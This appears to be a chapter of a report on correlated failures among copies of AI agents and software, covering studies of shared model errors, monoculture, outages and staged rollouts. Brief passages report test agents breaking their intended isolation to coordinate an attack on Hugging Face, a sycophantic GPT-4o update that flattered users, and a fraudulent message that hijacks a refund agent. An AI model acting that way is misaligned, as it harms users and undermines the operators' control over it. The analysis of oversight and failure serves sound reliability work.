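Majority voting still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report an average of about 700 failures per million tests for a single program and 40 for groups of three. The groups would have failed about once per million if the failures had been independent. Supporters of N-version programming objected that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the NASA-led study, which tested 20 programs written by a more elaborate method, had reached the same conclusion. They also stressed that they had shown independence to fail only for one small program, and that the result might not extend to others.

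Proving independence is harder still for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The retailer would have the same difficulty showing that its reviewing copies miss different errors, because the errors that matter most are too rare to appear in its tests.

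Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. On 429 of a million tests, at least two of those programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Most of the faulty programs had the same bug. They used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

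Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131, a smaller improvement than among the students' programs. More than half of the 387 came from a single program that failed 10,469 times. Voting is good at outvoting one bad program, but it did much less about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare copies of one model with a mixture of models. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems, discarded those that failed three basic tests, and combined the rest by voting in groups of three or five. Overall, voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When every solution in a group came from the same model, voting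 achieved 27% with three solutions and 24% with five. Even a mixture of models achieved less than half, which fits the evidence that models from different developers also tend to err alike.

Rewording the instructions made little difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, which is a bad sign for using copies to catch unusual cases. The problems came from contests, and several of the models were small or old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current agents or to refunds.

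### When one fix is enough

Shared errors need only one fix for every copy, and they are easier to notice than scattered ones. If a clerk checks 1,000 random refunds a day, they will find an error from the scattered fleet about once in 100 days. On the bunched fleet's bad day, they will find about ten, all with the new account-number format, and the cause will be obvious. Each scattered error might need its own investigation.

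The 2026 repeat of the experiment supports this. So many of the agents' programs confused the same two circles that a sentence in the specification about the smallest circle might have prevented most of the failures. Shared errors are easy to see once they happen in bulk, but older evidence suggests they can be hard to find before release. About half of the faults in the students' programs involved two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson suggested that shared faults may be more likely to survive debugging and testing. They later cited a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures, and reasoned that the people who write the tests are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers.

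Whether one fix is enough then depends on how soon somebody notices the errors and whether anyone can reverse them. Suppose the bank lets the retailer recall any payment within 24 hours. The clerk finds the ten errors that evening, an engineer corrects the instructions, and the retailer recalls all 10,000 payments with one command. The bunched fleet then takes less work to repair than the scattered fleet, whose 10,000 errors over 1,000 days each need a separate repair. If staff have to chase each payment individually, they can repair only 100 a day. To keep the errors down to that number, the retailer must stop the fleet within about 14 minutes, assuming that the errors are spread evenly over 24 hours. If nobody can recover the payments, correcting the instructions only prevents further errors.

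Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that detection cannot work at all against irreversible harm. They assume that a review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and their conclusion fits a single catastrophic act better than a long series of payments. Stopping the fleet partway through the bad day still prevents the remaining payments. The retailer could also hold every payment for a day so that a review could intercept it, but this would slow refunds for everyone.

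## How alike the errors of language models are

Even if the correlation between errors is only 0.001, the refund fleet can average ten errors a day and still have occasional days with hundreds. Researchers have rarely measured this correlation directly in working fleets. They have instead measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer, and how often one model gets the same result when it repeats a task.

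### Different models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Stanford University's leaderboard, Helm, has the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, has the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

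Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. A Helm question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random choice would produce 12.7% agreement, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Almost every pair on Helm, and every pair on Hugging Face, agreed more often than they would have by chance.

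For the CVs, the researchers correlated the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ones. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This figure is harder to interpret because CV ratings are subjective, and an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face, added 7.6 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. Models' trading behaviour also grows more alike as they become more capable. A retailer that wants a second model to check its refund agent needs one that is both accurate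 and different from the agent's own model, and these results suggest that the two aims conflict.

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors for no obvious reason. A model from Google and one from the company Writer were each wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A firm that bought both to check one against the other would have gained almost nothing.

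Agreement on wrong answers does not measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. If two retailers' agents both misread a new account-number format, both retailers lose money, even if the agents pay different wrong accounts. Agreement matters most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the marking model counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the marking model.

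### Forecasts of the same events

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The questions had been settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that did not happen has an error of +0.7.

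The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across pairs, and averaged 0.77. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be yes. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three were very confident and right. Leaving these out raised the average correlation slightly, to 0.78.

By the formula for correlated reviewers, three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro's estimate is 1.3. He contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but he took that range from earlier research and did not calculate it for the same questions. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question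 would have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they shared was a lack of knowledge. Some of the 0.77 probably comes from events that would have surprised almost anyone.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecasts before and after. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but it also moved towards what eventually happened, as forecasters should when they learn more. After accounting for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed about 2% of the gap between its forecast and the models', with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%.

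That result is weak evidence that people are immune. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Spiro calculates that detecting it reliably would take about 500 questions. The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to defer to them. People who know less about a subject may rely on a chatbot much more.

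Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from human writing. If so, a clerk reviewing the refund agent's work may share some of its blind spots. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors varied by subject in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Both overestimated the chance of a yes on technology questions by about 25 points. But five subjects are very few. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, though the later period had only 60 questions and chance could easily have produced the change.

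### What counts as independent

Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of them. Now suppose that half of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model gets 60% of the hard ones right. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both are wrong on 16% of those, or 8% of all questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would find twice as many joint failures as expected and conclude that the models were unusually alike.

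Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to much of the research on monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. They argue that an analyst can call models too similar only by comparing them with a baseline for independent models, and that the choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. Garg, one of the critics, also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

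To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from the design of exams. The probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. After estimating these values, the researchers subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. They used the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. When they treated all items as equally difficult, the correlations were large. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

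Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option that most models choose counts as a difficult item. Their baseline therefore absorbs much of the models' tendency to choose the same wrong answers, which Kim and colleagues set out to measure. Whether that is right depends on whether the option would tempt any competent reader or only language models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so they want analysts to justify the baseline before looking at the results.

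The answer also depends on which models the analyst includes, because the analyst estimates each question's difficulty from those models' answers. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the correlation left after accounting for difficulty was little more than noise, since a question that all of them miss looks hard. Similarities among the OpenAI models appeared when the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The same thing happened with simple statistical programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. This makes monoculture harder to measure when more of the models in the sample share the same errors.

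Jo and colleagues do not conclude that models are independent. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models fail together because the questions are hard or because the whole set of models is too alike to reveal the difference. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at, which the researchers accept as evidence of some monoculture. They recommend testing any claim against several reasonable baselines, and note that nobody yet has a suitable baseline for free-form text, which agents mostly produce.

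For a firm with a limited repair staff, the objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the size of the problem. In the example with easy and hard questions, both models fail on 8% of questions, whatever the cause. If some inputs are hard for every model, a second model will not help much, and the firm should send those inputs to a person. If the cause is shared training, a model built differently might catch the errors.

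### A better algorithm and worse decisions

The refund fleet has a bad day only after a shock, such as a new account-number format. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in a random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate who is still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the candidates independently of the other firm, or buy an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking.

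Suppose there are two equally good candidates and one bad one. A recruiter ranks the bad candidate first 30% of the time, second 40% and last 30%. An algorithm ranks the bad candidate first 10% of the time, second 60% and last 30%. The two good candidates are equally likely to come in either order. A firm hiring alone would prefer the algorithm, because it would hire the bad candidate 10% of the time instead of 30%.

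If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, so one of them hires the bad candidate 70% of the time. If both use recruiters, the firm that chooses first hires the bad candidate 30% of the time. In the other 70% of cases, the second firm's recruiter has to compare the bad candidate with the remaining good one, and gets it wrong half the time, which adds 35%. The total is 65%, so the two firms together do better with the less accurate recruiters. Each firm's chance of hiring the bad candidate is:

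| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 32.5% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 19% | 35% |

Each firm lowers its own risk by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with a 35% risk, compared with 32.5% if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a paradox in road planning, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

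The harm arises because the second firm hires the runner-up from the ranking the first firm used, instead of choosing from a new ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the result holds for any ranking method that meets two conditions. The second firm must do better by choosing from a new ranking than by taking the runner-up from the old one, and a firm must do better when its competitor chooses less accurately. Under those conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that makes both firms worse off.

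The theorem does not apply to all more accurate algorithms. If the algorithm in the example ranked the bad candidate second only 50% of the time and last 40%, one of the firms would hire that person 60% of the time, and both firms would gain from using it. The argument also depends on firms competing for the same candidates. One customer's refund does not use up another's, so the refund fleet does not have this problem, but agents that buy from a limited stock might.

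Kim and colleagues tested these ideas by simulating firms that use language models to rank real CVs. When every firm used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find a job than when firms used a mixture of models, as the theory predicts. However, firms did best when they used the newest model from each of five companies. Those models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

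The results for applicants were mixed. In a simulation with 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, random rankings would have left about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been poor matches for the job. But when all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

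### Copies of one model

In the hiring example, both firms get exactly the same ranking from the algorithm. The answers from copies of a language model vary more, because the model generates text partly at random. Researchers can measure this variation by giving one model the same task several times.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which an agent running on Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 tasks every time, failed 63 every time and had mixed results on the other 12. So five copies of the agent would all have succeeded or all have failed on 86% of the tasks. The correlation between the scores of two attempts at the same task was 0.78.

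These figures are unstable. Sonnet's scores varied between attempts on 25% of the 87 tasks, but on 46% when the researchers ran 50 of those tasks again with the same settings. On the same 50 tasks, the scores of an agent called GPT-Sol varied on only 18%, so how similar copies are depends on the model as well as the task.

The correlation of 0.78 applies to two copies that face the same task, but most pairs of refunds are different cases. If two refunds picked at random have a one in 1,000 chance of being the same kind of case, and copies' errors on the same kind of case correlate at 0.78, the correlation across the whole fleet would be about 0.0008. That would raise the standard deviation of the refund fleet's daily errors from 3 to about 90. The calculation is only illustrative, because an agent that fails most of its tasks may behave quite differently from one that errs once in 100,000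 refunds.

The errors that every copy shares are also the hardest to catch. A common way to find errors is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust the answers that vary. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, perhaps in different words, in all of 15 random attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) summarises how one detection method based on repeated questions performed in that research. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the method identified the wrong one 88% of the time when the model's errors varied between attempts, but 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than chance.

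*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* also reports that a model's errors become more consistent across attempts when it reasons step by step before answering. If this holds for agents, switching the refund agent to a model that reasons for longer might reduce errors but make the remaining ones more likely to occur in every copy at once.

Different prompts do not always remove shared errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several experimenters separately gave GPT-4.1 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, sampling many answers to each. The model was confidently wrong for every experimenter on 28% of the questions, and for at least one on 50%. Some of this similarity came from the test itself. A smaller version of the model tended to avoid option D whatever it said, and a few questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key. On contest mathematics problems,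 where the model had to produce a number, its confident errors were often scattered over many numbers. An agent that chooses from a short list of actions, such as "pay" or "refuse", may therefore repeat the same errors more than one that writes free text.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why retraining a model can fix some errors but not others. They consider a developer who trains several models on the same data and wants to avoid all of them failing the same person. Some errors come from chance events during training, and retraining with different random choices can remove them. Others come from gaps in the data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 loan applicants, a training set of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of containing no one from the group. Every model trained on that set may then reject qualified members of the group. Tripling the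 data cuts the chance of missing the group to about 5%.

Copies of an agent are more alike than these models because the copies come from a single training run. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one model kept writing similar code even when the researchers changed the prompt or the amount of randomness.

More variation would also have a drawback. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people lose trust in a system that approves a request one day and denies it the next. They also measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time. Two copies could look up different records in a different order and still make the same wrong payment, so differences in their activity logs don't prove that their errors are independent.

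### Agents that influence one another

Repeated tests like these show how alike copies are when they have no contact, so they would not have predicted how many agents acted together in July 2026. That month, about 1,200 test agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents posted messages within a few hours of the first one, and that hundreds joined the attack within hours. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected only a few agents when she began investigating.

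The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) warns that agents built on the same base model or using the same tools may fail together. It adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", though the risk may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. The July attack involved agents under test, so it adds little evidence about deployed systems.

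## One update that reaches every copy at once

Copies can also start making the same error because one update changes all of them at once. The best-documented cases come from ordinary software. Companies have long been able to update millions of machines within minutes, and some have published detailed accounts of updates that failed.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the two ways the company updates Falcon. New versions of the program go through lengthy testing, including Microsoft certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of patterns that describe the latest attacks. These files contain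 data, not program code, so Falcon can start looking for a new attack without a new version.

In February 2024, a new version of Falcon began looking for attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 pieces of information to compare with each pattern, but the code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the automated tests and the first several pattern files sent to customers all had a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, in the 21st position. Falcon therefore never tried to read the missing value.

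On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st position. The program that checks new files approved them because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, accessed invalid memory and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company withdrew it at 05:27, after 78 minutes, as Cybersecurity Dive reported from a regulatory filing. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 for each minute the file was available. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers include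 many large organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected only machines that had not yet received it. Falcon's kernel driver loads early when a computer starts, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than 8 million machines restarting and crashing in a loop. A correction usually spreads through a fleet as easily as an error, but these machines could not simply wait for a corrected file to arrive over the network. TechTarget (2024) reported that Microsoft offered a tool that let staff start a machine from a USB stick, and suggested starting it over a local network or reinstalling its software if that failed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Falcon installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the update.

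CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with a specific value. It also introduced a staged rollout. New patterns now go to a small group of test machines first, then to successively larger groups only if nothing goes wrong, with a pause at each stage to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new patterns.

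### Slow code and fast data

Google released the code that caused its outage of 12 June 2025 in stages, but the staged release did not reveal the fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's own report on the outage, which disrupted payments at Ventrata, a Google customer. The fault was in Service Control, a Google program that checks whether each request to the company's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, engineers added a new quota check to the program and released it one region at a time. No policy used the new check yet, so the faulty code did not run during the release and nothing went wrong.

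On 12 June, Google added a quota policy that contained blank fields by mistake. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the new check everywhere within 40 minutes, using an off switch they had built into it. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a database they shared.

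Google concluded that it could have caught the fault with a feature flag, a setting that turns on a new function for a few projects at a time. It also promised to roll out global data in steps, even where the business wants every region to have the same data almost instantly.

Cloudflare (2025) describes a similar failure on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its products scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The scoring model uses a file that lists the traits to consider. A database query produces a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines. That day, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to list traits more than once. The file normally held about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. When the duplicates pushed the file over that limit, the software crashed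 and visitors saw error pages.

Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so good and bad files alternated for a while, and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, but most traffic took about three hours to recover.

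In all three outages, the fault went unnoticed until new data triggered it. CrowdStrike and Google had tested their code carefully, but their data reached customers through a faster route with fewer checks. The retailer can likewise change an agent's instructions without changing the program.

Some Cloudflare customers were still using an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero, marking it as coming from a bot. Sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors, even though the software appeared to be working.

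### When a model gets worse without crashing

An AI model can keep answering users after a faulty update instead of crashing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

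OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the model anyway. It did well in most tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

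OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the sycophancy together. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The trial with a small group of users was in effect the first stage of a staged rollout. It failed to catch the sycophancy because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the model, and sycophancy can make people like a model more.

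Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 took much longer to find. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from 5 August it sent 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread requests among its servers unintentionally raised this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

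Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other, a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, could make the model skip the most likely next word. Engineers exposed this bug when they removed a workaround that had hidden it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. The complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the failed conversations. For more than three weeks, the error sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, which had the same effect as an unplanned staged rollout. Nobody found it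 before the share had grown twentyfold.

These faults affected only part of Anthropic's traffic, so they are not examples of every copy failing together. They are evidence of how long a shared fault can last when it only makes answers worse. A similar sequence followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the products built around its models:

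- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it on every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had made earlier choices.
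- On 16 April, it told the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in a final answer. This hurt the quality of their code, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found one test on which the models scored 3% lower only after they removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of tests.

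InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions, and others said Anthropic's earlier responses had made them feel "gaslit". Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for changes that might make its models less capable.

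AI services can also fail in obvious ways, and engineers then find the fault quickly. On 27 February 2026, Google changed a setting in a safety filter that all its Gemini models share (Google Cloud, 2026). Customers began receiving error messages, an automatic alarm alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and service was back to normal in just under two hours.

| Faulty change | What users noticed | Time until the company reversed, disabled or fixed it |
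|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike pattern file, July 2024 | Crashed machines | 78 minutes |
| Google quota policy, June 2025 | Failed requests | 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare trait file, November 2025 | Error pages | About 3 hours |
| Google safety filter, February 2026 | Error messages | About 2 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | About 4 days |
| Anthropic's misdirected requests, August 2025 | Worse answers | 30 days |
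| Anthropic's reduced reasoning, March 2026 | Worse answers | 34 days |
| Anthropic's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Forgetfulness | 15 days |

Eight cases are too few for a reliable average. Companies write such accounts only about faults they have found, so the table leaves out unnoticed ones, and the real gap may be larger.

Once engineers find the cause, a model is easier to repair than a crashed machine, because the provider controls the servers its copies run on. But a model that has become worse keeps acting, whereas a crashed machine stops. If an update crashed the refund fleet, customers would wait longer for their money, but if it made the agents slightly more likely to get account numbers wrong, the fleet would keep sending money to strangers until somebody noticed.

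### A staged rollout in the refund fleet

Suppose the retailer rewrites the refund agent's instructions. In the worst case, the new instructions make every refund wrong, and the manager stops the updated copies after an hour. The fleet settles about 41,700 refunds an hour, so if every copy receives the new instructions at once, about 41,700 refunds are wrong. If only 1% of copies receive them, about 417 are wrong. Staff who can fix 100 errors a day would clear 417 in just over four days, but 41,700 would take them more than a year.

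Most faults affect only some refunds, so they are harder to see. If all 417 refunds in the first hour are correct, the retailer can conclude from the 3/n rule only that the error rate is probably below 0.7%. At that rate, the full fleet would make about 7,200 errors a day. If the retailer kept 1% of copies on the new instructions for three days, it would have 30,000 refunds to check. If all were correct, the upper bound would fall to one error in 10,000, or 100 a day across the whole fleet, which is as many as the staff can fix.

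A clerk who checks 1,000 refunds a day would need 30 days to check those refunds, so the retailer would need ten clerks to finish in three days. A random sample of 1,000 refunds from the whole fleet would include only about ten from the updated copies. The retailer could save work by automatically comparing the updated copies with the rest, for example on average payment or number of complaints. But overpaid customers may not complain, and the retailer could repeat OpenAI's mistake by relying on a measure that looks good because of the fault.

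A staged rollout can reveal only faults that occur during the early stages. Google's new check went through every region without a problem because nothing triggered it. The refund agent's new instructions could work for three days and then fail on a kind of refund that customers request only after Christmas. A staged rollout also wouldn't help with the new account-number format, because the bank's change reaches every copy through the customers' details, whichever instructions that copy has.

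The retailer also cannot roll out changes in stages if it does not control them. If its model provider alters the model for all customers at once, every refund agent changes too. Anthropic's 2026 changes affected its coding products and a kit for building agents, but not its programming interface, so a retailer whose agents connected directly to the interface would have avoided them. The 2025 faults did affect the interface. A provider could let customers decide when to accept a change, as CrowdStrike now does, although customers who delayed would also wait longer for improvements.

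### The cost of waiting

The main objection to staged rollouts is that they delay security fixes. CrowdStrike's pattern files let Falcon recognise an attack soon after the company's engineers learn of it, and Cloudflare says it must update its bot file often and quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. If either company waited several days at each stage, attackers would have that time to exploit customers who did not yet have the update. But hurried fixes can also cause outages. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, lasting about 25 minutes, after it changed settings to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in software that many websites use.

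A series of outages in November 2026 drew wider attention to the problem. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a failure of Microsoft's email and office services on 11 November and a network fault at the US aviation regulator on 13 November that stopped flights from taking off for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments on 16 November, and the next day Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency all had problems. The US government said it had no indication that the latest outages were linked.

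In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) reports that most of the outages had been attributed to software patching, though JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug and the aviation regulator blamed a flood of traffic on old equipment. The clearest link to urgent patching is at the National Security Agency. AI had recently helped to find security holes in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the agency's systems did not come back up properly after staff patched them, although the agency itself described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

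Microsoft said that "AI / agents" did not cause its outage. It blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and also cited increased traffic and reduced server capacity. Microsoft did not say whether the fix was a security patch. The company had been installing it for months without finding the defect. As at Google, the gradual release did not expose the defect until the conditions that triggered it arose.

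These outages are weak evidence that hurried patching is making failures more common. Walker reports nearly six million complaints about outages in the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were an old kind of failure, in which one fault overloads the next system, and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Even if she is right, AI could lead to more hurried updates by finding more security holes, without any agent making an error.

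The retailer can estimate when a short delay is worth the risk. Suppose a fraudster has found a message that tricks the refund fleet into 500 wrong payments an hour, and an engineer has written new instructions that stop it. If only 1% of copies receive them for the first hour, the other 99% will make about 495 fraudulent payments. If every copy receives them at once, the fraud stops immediately, but there is a small chance that the new instructions make every refund wrong. About 41,700 refunds would then go wrong before the manager intervened, compared with 417 if only 1% of copies had the new instructions. The delay is worth it if the chance of such a mistake is above about 1.2%, or one urgent fix in 80. This assumes that the manager would notice the mistake within the hour. If nobody would, the delay allows 495 fraudulent payments without preventing any wrong refunds.

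## Harm done before anyone can stop it

The damage a fault does depends on how many wrong actions the fleet completes before somebody stops it. The exposure window is the time from the first harmful action until the fleet has stopped, and the number of errors in it is

errors = actions per minute × share that go wrong × minutes in the window

The refund fleet settles about 700 refunds a minute, so a fault that spoils 1% of them produces about seven errors a minute. That comes to about 310 errors in 45 minutes, or about 3,300 if nobody notices for eight hours overnight. Staff who can fix 100 errors a day would need just over three days to fix 310 and more than a month to fix 3,300.

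Speed therefore matters only relative to how quickly someone stops the agents. A fleet that works ten times as fast does no more harm if its manager stops it in a tenth of the time. A single copy with the same fault makes one error a day, but if nobody notices for ten months, it makes about as many errors as the whole fleet does in 45 minutes.

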